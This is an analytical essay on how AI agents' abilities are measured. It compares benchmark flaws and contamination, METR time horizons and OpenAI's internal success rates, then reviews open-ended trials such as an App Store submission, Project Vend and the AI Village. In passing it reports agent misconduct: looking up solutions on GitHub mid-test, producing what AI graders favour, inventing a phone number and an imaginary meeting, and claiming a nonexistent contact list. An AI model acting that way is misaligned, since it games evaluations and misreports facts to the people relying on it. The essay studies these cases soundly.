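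A tester could learn more by giving some agents the issue alone and others the issue with a list of everything the project expects. If the list prevented most rejections, the agents could evidently meet the requirements but hadn't found them. If it made little difference, the main problem would be the coding. The handover study *Take It From Here* tried something similar and found only a small improvement, but its requirements were buried in long conversations, so the result may not apply to projects whose conventions are visible in the code.

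Rejections in everyday use are even harder to interpret. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes a study that classified agents' rejected submissions by hand. Most had failed because reviewers abandoned them, because they duplicated other work, or because the program no longer built or passed its tests. We learn almost nothing about an agent from a submission that reviewers abandoned. A duplicate suggests that nobody checked what was already under way, but the person who assigned the job may have been at fault.

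### Why scores can be too high

Weak tests are only one reason a structured test can overstate ability. Another is that developers can train a model on whatever they can grade. Kapoor and colleagues make this point and note that evaluation platforms such as Harbor are also used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and a program rewards its successes. Even if developers hold back the test tasks, the practice tasks can closely resemble them.

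Results on work that is hard to grade automatically fit this explanation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The same models do much better at coding. But designing a good evaluation may be harder than most coding tasks, so the difference may not be due to training on gradable work.

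Contamination, when a model's training data includes the test's questions or answers, is a more direct problem. Testers of formal planning disguise the names in their puzzles to guard against it. Software benchmarks are especially vulnerable because their tasks usually come from public projects. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), researchers had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, changing its approach over up to 15 turns. All three models reproduced details of some solutions or task descriptions from memory, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

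An agent can also exploit the checker or look up the answer while it works. In METR's first study, the agent several times found the human developers' solution on GitHub, and METR excluded those runs. Finding the answer online takes some initiative, but it isn't the ability METR wanted to measure. When a language model does the grading, an agent can also score well by producing what the grader tends to favor. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is his impression, not a measurement, but it describes how a model can score highly and still disappoint users.

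### Why scores can be too low

Some tests reject correct work. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so this figure is not an estimate for the whole benchmark.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that enforced details a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool read type information from Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a working solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests covered work that the description left out. For example, the developers of a mathematics library had fixed three problems in one change.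 The task described only the third, but the tests checked all three.

These hidden requirements differ from the unwritten ones in METR's studies. An agent can learn a project's documentation standards by inspecting the project, but it cannot work out by planning what name a developer happened to choose for a function. The name could still be in a model's training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of a later version. An overly strict test thus lowers the scores of capable models whose training data lacks the answer, while models trained on the answer can still pass.

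Other causes, such as blocked web pages, awkward output formats and limited budgets, lie outside the tests. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require a particular format, which can itself be difficult to produce. Kapoor and colleagues note that a single run in which Claude agents built a C compiler cost about $20,000. That is too expensive to repeat for each of several hundred tasks, so benchmarks tend to consist of work that an agent can attempt cheaply.

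Some of the gap between passing tests and doing the job may also come from weak elicitation rather than from the model. In its first study, METR used a basic scaffold and spent only a few hours improving the instructions. This may have lowered the agent's test results, but it probably lowered the number of mergeable submissions more, because a few good examples from each project could have shown the agent what maintainers expect.

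### Checking the passes and the failures

A single benchmark can contain all these errors, so a tester has to establish for each test whether the score is too high or too low. This requires people to review some of the work that passed and some that failed, as METR did for SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers who reviewed failed submissions for 27 issues found only one issue for which the tests had rejected valid work.

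OpenAI's 59.4% doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the two studies counted different things. OpenAI looked at tasks that a strong model often failed and counted those with faults that could cause a correct solution to be rejected. METR checked whether the tests had actually rejected good work by particular agents, using a small, non-random sample. Both findings can be right if the tests are too lenient on most tasks and too strict on the hardest ones. Overly strict tests would then matter more as models improve, because the faulty tasks make up more of what the models still fail. By February 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, which left about 95 of the 500 tasks unsolved, and OpenAI had found faults in 82 tasks.

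OpenAI responded by recommending another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with a final human check found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while a separate review by engineers found 249. Over-strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions mostly make scores too low, while tests that check too little make them too high. The engineers named too little checking as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the automated review.

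The high pass rate is itself suspicious. A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 tasks. Even if it solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones by the automated count, or 105 by the engineers' count. Tests that check too little can account for about 30 of the 56, or 69 of the 105. The model passed the rest despite faults that should have made passing harder. It may have guessed or remembered the intended details, and some of the tests may reject only certain correct solutions. The score alone doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

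Better grading can close part of the gap between passing and doing the job. *Introducing FrontierCode*, from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, presents a benchmark for which more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote down what "mergeable" means in their projects. They spent over 40 hours on each task, and Cognition reports that the benchmark wrongly accepts bad work 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro. A submission scores zero if it fails any essential criterion or if the model unfairly looked up a solution, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

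FrontierCode is still a structured test, so a checker's failure to catch unwritten requirements is not by itself a reason to turn to deployment. Often the requirements are unwritten only because nobody has paid an expert to write them down. But the expert can include only the requirements they think of, and developers can also train on the criteria once they exist.

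## Benchmark time horizons and success in everyday use

Better grading can bring test scores closer to results at work, but it's hard to know how close without records of the work itself. AI developers have begun to publish records of how often agents succeed at tasks assigned by the developers' own staff. On METR's benchmark, the best public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. Inside OpenAI, agents complete slightly less than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Part of this gap arises because METR and OpenAI count hours differently, draw on different tasks and use different judges. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it appears for premise 4, that success under fixed conditions doesn't reliably predict success under open ones.

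### How METR builds a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work. They wanted a scale based on human ability, so they used the time people need to complete a task.

METR first times people on the tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Leaving out the people who failed may make the hardest tasks look shorter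 than they are.

An agent then attempts each task six times. Programs grade the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating. Success usually becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR summarizes the decline with a logistic curve, which can be written as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h / t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b is how steeply p falls each time t doubles. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is the value of t at which the right side equals ln 4, or about 1.39. If b is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of just under four hours. The gap between the two horizons is wider when b is smaller.

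A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average over tasks of that length, and the agent's chance on a particular task may be much higher or lower. When METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was then about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest.

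METR also tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they combine many short, independent ones. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem. The hundred independent renames that Peng and colleagues describe would therefore not count as a long task.

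### The November 2026 figures

Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year.

The new tasks were needed because the benchmark had few long tasks with measured human times. An earlier version had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the lengths of the other 26. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that version, and the uncertainty was already large well below that length. Lee reported in April 2026 that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

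The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR moved from an older set of 170 tasks to the set of 228, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Horizons grew rapidly and exponentially on both sets, so the trend deserves more trust than any one model's exact horizon.

Automatic grading still limits which tasks the time horizon can cover. The November study also included work that calls for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring arguments is a different ability from finishing a long piece of software, and there is no obvious way to measure it in hours.

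### A constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple explanation for why success falls with length. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then

p = 0.5^(t / h)

where h is again the 50% horizon. This is the arithmetic of accumulated errors, with minutes in place of stages. The 80% horizon is h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32h, so it should always be about a third of the 50% horizon.

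Measured ratios are often lower. The LessWrong post *tdko's Shortform* (2025) lists METR's early figures for GPT-5 as 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, whereas Ord's constant failure rate model predicts 44 minutes at 80%. For OpenAI's o3, the post lists 92 and 20 minutes, and the model predicts 30 minutes at 80%. Both AI models failed more often on short tasks than Ord's model predicts from their 50% horizons, and the fitted curves imply that they succeeded more often on long ones.

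The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for a given agent, as GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks show. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half of all three-hour tasks and a 2% chance on the other half, for an average of 46%. If every task became twice as long and the failure rate per minute stayed the same, each success rate would be squared, giving 81% and almost zero. The average would fall only to about 41%. If the agent had started with a 46% chance on every task, the average would have fallen to 21%. The curve of success rate against task length can therefore look much flatter for a mix of tasks than for any one of them.

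This limits what we can learn about planning from the shape of a horizon curve. An agent that planned worse as tasks grew longer should fail more often on long tasks than a constant failure rate would imply. METR's curves show no sign of this, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks could hide it. To check, a tester would have to lengthen the same task and compare the results, as in the controlled comparisons of separate and continuous work.

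### OpenAI's records of everyday use

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how often AI agents succeeded at coding tasks in the company's own research organization. Another AI agent reviewed records of coding sessions, judged whether the requested task had succeeded, and sorted tasks by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI excluded sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths, but in the six months before the report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

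The sessions left out may include hidden failures, because a researcher who gives up on an agent's work may leave no clear record of it. If this happens often, the published rates are too high. The classifier may also miss faults that come to light later. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct.

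In the November report, also called *Research acceleration*, the estimated success rate of agents working on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Ramez Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026) that OpenAI had updated its method since September, so figures from the two reports shouldn't be combined into one trend.

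Success also varied widely by kind of work. The figures in the table are OpenAI's, except the two for technical questions and for training and evaluation environments, which come from a Russian account, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
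| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

TechRadar also reports figures for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. An average for "research tasks" therefore depends heavily on which tasks the staff hand over.

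Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. This effect could be large. Suppose agents did only two kinds of work, monitoring at 79% and inference code at 25%. If monitoring's share of the tasks rose from one-fifth to two-fifths, the average would rise from 36% to 47% even if the agents had not improved.

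OpenAI's September report gives some reason to suspect a shift of this kind. Monitoring and technical help, the two categories of agent use with the highest success rates in the table, were among those that grew most notably between January and August. But the growth figures measure how much text the agents produced, not how many tasks they received, and they don't show whether the mix changed among tasks of the same length. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they came to trust them, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was.

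### A time horizon for everyday use

OpenAI's two success rates are enough to calculate a rough time horizon with METR's formula. The results in the table below are the author's calculation, not figures from OpenAI or METR. The calculation places each rate at the geometric midpoint of its time range, which is 2.83 hours for the two-to-four-hour range and 5.66 hours for the four-to-eight-hour range.

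In October, the natural logarithm of the odds was ln(0.46 / 0.54) = −0.160 at the first point and ln(0.35 / 0.65) = −0.619 at the second. The points are one doubling apart, so b is the difference, 0.459. The curve reaches 50% at 0.160 / 0.459 = 0.35 doublings below 2.83 hours, which is 2.2 hours. It reaches 80% at (1.386 + 0.160) / 0.459 = 3.37 doublings below 2.83 hours, or about 16 minutes.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
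|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October 50% horizon is close to the data and fairly stable, but the 80% horizon is an extrapolation to tasks about a tenth as long as those at the shorter of the two data points. If success on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be less than ten minutes. The same changes would move the 50% horizon only to 2.3 and 2.1 hours. Two points are also too few to check whether a logistic curve is the right shape, because one can be drawn through any two success rates that fall with length.

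With that caution, the October curve is very flat. Its 80% horizon is an eighth of its 50% horizon, compared with nearly a fifth for GPT-5 on METR's tasks and a third under Ord's model. The raw figures show the same pattern even without a curve. If the failure rate were constant, an agent that succeeds 46% of the time at one task length would succeed 21% of the time (0.46²) at twice that length, but OpenAI's agents succeeded 35% of the time.

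### Naam's case against the benchmarks

Naam, a writer, argues that benchmark horizons and the forecasts built on them greatly overstate what agents can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. He focuses on the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, which he estimates is about 16 minutes for OpenAI's agents. His figure matches the table's only by coincidence, because he adjusted his upward to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

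Google DeepMind published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released its model Gemini 4 Argon. Naam reads it as showing 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes. Two companies with different models and staff report roughly similar results, so the low number is less likely to be due to a peculiarity of OpenAI's records.

He compares these figures with the horizons that current models would be expected to have on METR's benchmark. The expected horizons are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, which implies 80% horizons of about nine hours and six hours respectively. Naam estimates them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, rather than measuring them directly. He uses a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five additional points. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so a small error in the rule could change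 it considerably. On the METR chart he reproduces, Claude Mythos Preview has the longest 80% horizon, at four hours, which is 15 times his figure for OpenAI.

He also criticizes *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI progress accelerates very quickly. He finds that it overestimated the length of real tasks more than a hundredfold, and that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

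The argument about growth depends heavily on the choice of 80%. In the calculation above, the 80% horizon barely moved between March and October, while the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, or one doubling every five months. This is slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, but not drastically so. The calculation covers a longer period than Naam's and uses less of the data, so it can't refute him, but it shows that the same records can look like near stagnation or rapid progress depending on the success rate used.

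For a manager who needs reliable results, the 80% level is more relevant, and even that may be too low. Naam is right about this, and METR itself states that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do eight hours of a professional's ordinary work. Independent evidence supports this. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a test of six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's own index, met the standard the group expects of an employee.

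### Why the two kinds of hours differ

The largest known difference is whose working time defines a task's length. METR uses contractors who have never seen the project before, and compares them to new hires. Someone who has worked on the same code for a year could be much faster, by up to ten times according to Naam. OpenAI estimates how long a person would take on tasks from its own projects, so its estimates probably assume someone who already knows those projects. A task that counts as 16 minutes at OpenAI might therefore count as more than two hours at METR. The agent, however, starts with about as little knowledge of the project as a new hire.

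Naam acknowledges this difference but replies that the gaps he found are far more than tenfold. That is true at an 80% success rate. At 50%, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours calculated from OpenAI's records, so a tenfold allowance would remove nearly all of the gap. But ten is an upper estimate, and OpenAI doesn't say how well its imagined person knows the project.

The two judges also set different standards. A program decides whether an agent passes METR's tasks, while OpenAI's classifier looks for evidence that the job succeeded. Changing the judge can have a large effect: Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon fell about sixfold when maintainers replaced the tests. Multiplied together, a sixfold effect and a tenfold one would more than explain Naam's factor of 33, but they come from different tasks and may overlap, and nobody has shown that either applies in full at OpenAI. Until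 someone measures these effects, no one can say how large the remaining difference in ability is.

Real requests are also less clear than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have explicit success criteria. A researcher who asks an agent to "find out why this run is slow" may not mention that half the team already suspects the data loader, or that the run has to finish by Thursday. Some requests can't be fulfilled at all. Naam adjusts for these and says his overall conclusions hardly change. But his adjustment doesn't resolve how to count an agent that responds to a vague request with a sensible question. If the researcher's answer counts as help, a measure of unaided success penalizes the agent for asking, even when a good colleague would have asked too.

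The models also differ. METR's 27-hour figure is for the best public model it had tested by November, while OpenAI's success rates cover whatever models its staff were using up to October. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on the day of OpenAI's report. At METR's rate of growth, a two-month lag would account for a factor of about 1.5, which is small compared with the other factors.

Everyday failures still count when an agent lacks context or misreads a request, because it has not done the job. As premise 4 would suggest, METR's horizon is a poor guide to how long a task OpenAI's staff can safely delegate. It seems to be a better guide to the direction of change, since success rose in both settings, although the increases differed in size and there is some doubt about which tasks the staff delegated.

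### How much of the gap is planning?

Naam's most striking figure, that agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take an insider 9 or 16 minutes, is among the weaker evidence about long-range planning. Tasks this short leave little room for planning far ahead, so most of the failures presumably come from missing context, misread requests or broken tools. These problems would also cause failures on longer tasks.

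The flat curve supports this reading. If poor long-range planning were the main cause of failure, success should drop sharply between two-to-four-hour tasks and four-to-eight-hour ones. It drops from 46% to 35%, much less than it would under a constant failure rate. This may be because researchers hand over long tasks only when they are unusually well defined, so the longer tasks in the records may need less planning than a typical day's work.

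The differences between kinds of work are more suggestive, but they don't isolate planning either. Agents do well at monitoring, which mainly requires them to keep watching and notice what is wrong, and badly at inference code, where many parts have to work together. They may do badly at inference code because they plan poorly or because it requires specialized knowledge. OpenAI could learn more by making the comparison that Peng and colleagues suggest, with researchers listing the steps for a random half of such tasks.

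METR's benchmark has the opposite limitation, because it leaves out some of the conditions that make planning hard. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (2026), quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. The tasks involve no other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. An agent that can undo almost any action and has ample resources can get far by trial and error. Long debugging tasks still require an agent to keep track of what it has learned and decide what to try next, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. But a long horizon on tasks where mistakes matter little is weak evidence that an agent would protect a small budget or avoid an irreversible error.

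Records of real work at OpenAI don't fill this gap, because people do most of the planning before an agent receives a task. In the September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced, and researchers still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. According to Infobae, the pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. TechRadar lists experiment planning among the things agents still do poorly, but this is a judgment, not a measured success rate.

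A delegated task is therefore usually one stage of a person's plan. The agent may have to plan within that stage, but it rarely has to decide what the stages should be or whether to abandon the project. Success rates for such tasks provide little evidence of how well agents make those decisions, even though the work is real and loosely specified. Testing that requires giving an agent a whole project. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two such trials, in which neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first day and both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

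## Open-ended trials and what they revealed about planning

An agent given a whole project has to choose the stages itself, divide up the time and money, and drop approaches that don't work. Researchers have tried this with an app, several shops, charity fundraisers and two research papers. According to premise 5, deployment with little human help leaves the goal, the information, the actions and the grading open, though some of these trials left much more open than others.

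Kapoor and colleagues use five criteria to decide whether a trial is an open-world evaluation:

- The agent works in a real setting, with live users, services or platforms.
- The task would take a person days or weeks, and many of its steps depend on one another.
- There is only one task, or few enough for someone to examine each attempt closely.
- People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under study.
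- The testers judge the result mainly by reading the agent's logs, not by a single score.

No single criterion decides whether a trial counts as an open-world evaluation. The project in which Claude agents built a C compiler counts even though it ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. A month of running the delivery service would meet all five criteria. But only the first two concern the work itself, and neither requires an open goal. A trial can meet every criterion and still have a goal and a standard of success as fixed as a puzzle's, so premise 5 needs checking for each trial.

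### Publishing an app

Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They kept the app simple because they were more interested in the publishing process than in the programming. A developer has to sign the app with Apple's certificates, prepare screenshots and a description, put a privacy policy on a public web page, fill in compliance forms and deal with Apple's reviewers. The trial would succeed if the app appeared in the store. The team also counted how often a person had to help.

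The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had administrator rights on a virtual Mac, where it could run commands, see the screen and click, and it had accounts with GitHub, Gmail and Apple's developer program. Setup took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model fees. The team did two dry runs, stopping before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers, and fixed the scaffold faults that these runs exposed. They told the agent that this was an evaluation and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it.

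In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. It then checked for Apple's decision every five minutes for ten days, until Apple approved the app without objections. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking.

People intervened five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent. Other interventions were needed because Apple deliberately prevents software from approving two-factor login prompts and because OpenClaw crashed once and had to be restarted. The agent's mistake was failing to find login details that the team had already supplied. In a footnote to their essay, Kapoor and colleagues explain that a team member suggested reusing the old details, and that the agent then found a different key that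 still worked. The logs also showed an error that nobody had noticed at the time, when the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for the real one.

Little of this was planning. The 45 minutes did require some ordering, since the privacy policy had to be online before the agent could enter its address in the form. But Apple's requirements are much the same for every simple app, so the agent could follow a familiar routine, as a planner can in Blocksworld. A rejection would have forced the agent to revise its plan, but Apple didn't reject anything.

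The best evidence of planning comes from the ten days the agent spent waiting. Partway through, without prompting, it began handing the checks to subagents, which didn't have to reread its whole history, and shortened its memory files. This cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. Ten days at the higher rate would have cost about $8,400. The waste came from the five-minute interval between checks, which the team had set.

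The App Store trial therefore supports premise 5 only weakly. The setting was real, but the goal was fixed and the grading depended on whether Apple approved the app. Apple's approval was also a lenient check, because the published app has a sound switch that does nothing and a store screenshot with obvious formatting errors. A structured test with an imitation of Apple's website, a login that sometimes fails and a long delay could have shown most of the same strengths and weaknesses. Agents in τ^τ-Bench hardly ever asked the client for missing facts, a failure similar to inventing the phone number.

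Only a real submission could show that Apple's reviewers would let such an app through. Kapoor and colleagues were concerned that spammers could use agents to submit thousands of apps, and warned Apple four weeks before publishing. This concern justified a real-world trial, but it has little to do with planning.

### Running a shop

Project Vend left more decisions to the agent. In its first phase, in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent chose the stock, set the prices, arranged deliveries and talked to customers through the office chat system. Part of the shop was simulated. The agent's email tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent. The customers were real, but many were Anthropic employees trying to make the agent misbehave.

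The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that the agent ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where employees could get it for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. The largest loss came from metal cubes, which it bought in quantity and sold for less than it had paid.

The agent's handling of discounts is the clearest planning failure. An employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic staff because staff made up 99% of customers. The agent agreed and announced it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. In YC-Bench, the simulated year with dishonest clients, agents likewise wrote down sensible rules and then broke them. This failure had already appeared in the shop, but the simulation could measure it across 36 runs without risking real money.

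The agent behaved more strangely at the end of March, when it invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, then told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal the next day, after recording an imaginary meeting in which someone had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or why it ended, so this is hardly evidence that the agent can recover from its errors.

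Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent was given a customer database, a browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Two other agents were added, one to design merchandise and one to serve as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

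One of the most effective changes was a rule that the agent had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer. Adding an AI chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% afterwards, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It and the agent sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". Because both ran on the same underlying model, one was unlikely to correct the other's mistakes.

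The better results can't be confidently attributed to the newer models, because the tools and instructions also improved and the employees grew tired of asking for special deals. People also added the research rule to the agent's plan after watching it fail. A checklist like this makes the business more reliable by turning part of an open problem into a fixed one. Deployments therefore tend to become less open-ended the longer their owners work on them, which complicates premise 5.

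Some of the surprises would have been hard to put in a simulation. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both managers were ready to agree when another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A designer who had never heard of the law could not have included it. But now that the problem is known, a simulation could easily test whether an agent checks that an unusual deal is legal before agreeing to it.

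In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that Kapoor and colleagues describe as the third phase of the project. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the agent, called Luna, received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. It posted job advertisements, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also made mistakes in the work schedule and placed large, unnecessary orders, including one for candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

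Early revenue was only about $2,000. The Retail Owners Institute quotes co-founder Axel Backlund as saying that Luna can do each necessary task individually, but that making a profit may need "something more strategic". His comment fits the idea that planning is a separate ability from carrying out the steps, but it is a founder's impression from the opening weeks, when many new shops lose money. By June, according to Fortune (2026), a lead agent was directing subagents for purchasing, logistics and customer messages. Andon Labs formally employed the two full-time workers, who did the physical work.

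Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the company's account of the first week. Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

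In formal planning terms, cooking eggs has a precondition that the café didn't meet. Language models can respect hundreds of preconditions when a PDDL file lists them all, but nobody had written such a list for the café, and Mona didn't ask before ordering. A structured test can also include this difficulty by leaving the agent to look up the facts it needs, as YC-Bench did. Its agents often assigned too few employees to a task without checking how much work it involved.

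### Goals that last for weeks

The goals in the AI Village are vaguer than making a profit. AI Digest, which runs the project, gives each agent a computer, internet access and a Google account, and connects the agents through a group chat. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that 19 models pursued 16 goals between April and December 2025, for 20 to 80 hours each. The goals included raising money for charity, reducing global poverty and finding readers for a newsletter.

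At first, people could join the chat and help, and the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. After AI Digest closed the chat to people, the agents gained 98 newsletter subscribers and recruited 39 participants for an experiment of their own design. They managed the practical steps of the experiment but left out an essential one, a control condition, so there was nothing to compare the results with.

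Several agents lost sight of their goals, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, which neglected their assignments for weeks to work on spreadsheets. When o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist, the other agents accepted the claim, and each spent more than eight hours searching for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks failing to list a product for sale because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It had recorded earlier misclicks in its memory as software bugs, and then interpreted new ones the same way.

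Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect in a controlled setting, where models made more mistakes after the researchers put wrong answers into the models' record. The Village could not isolate the cause this way because each model had only one running copy with one memory. Tekofsky acknowledges that a fresh copy of Gemini might have behaved differently. A tester could check this by giving the same agent the same task with and without the record of misclicks.

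Newer models did better. GPT-5.2 didn't repeat o3's habits, and Gemini 3 Pro kept working after setbacks. Claude Opus 4.5 produced 18 exhibits for a digital museum, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 produced 8. This comparison is better evidence of progress than Project Vend's profits, because the old and new models worked on the same goal at the same time, with the same tools. But it mostly measures speed and accuracy. Tekofsky notes that even late-2025 agents often became less effective after finishing the most obvious tasks, which is when an agent most needs to plan.

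The Village repeated its charity fundraiser in 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. Tekofsky (2026) reports in *More capable AI, less money raised* that they collected only $510, which she attributes mainly to a lack of human interest. Donations in 2025 had come largely from people following the project, but in 2026 people could no longer take part in the chat, and a fundraiser run by AI was less novel.

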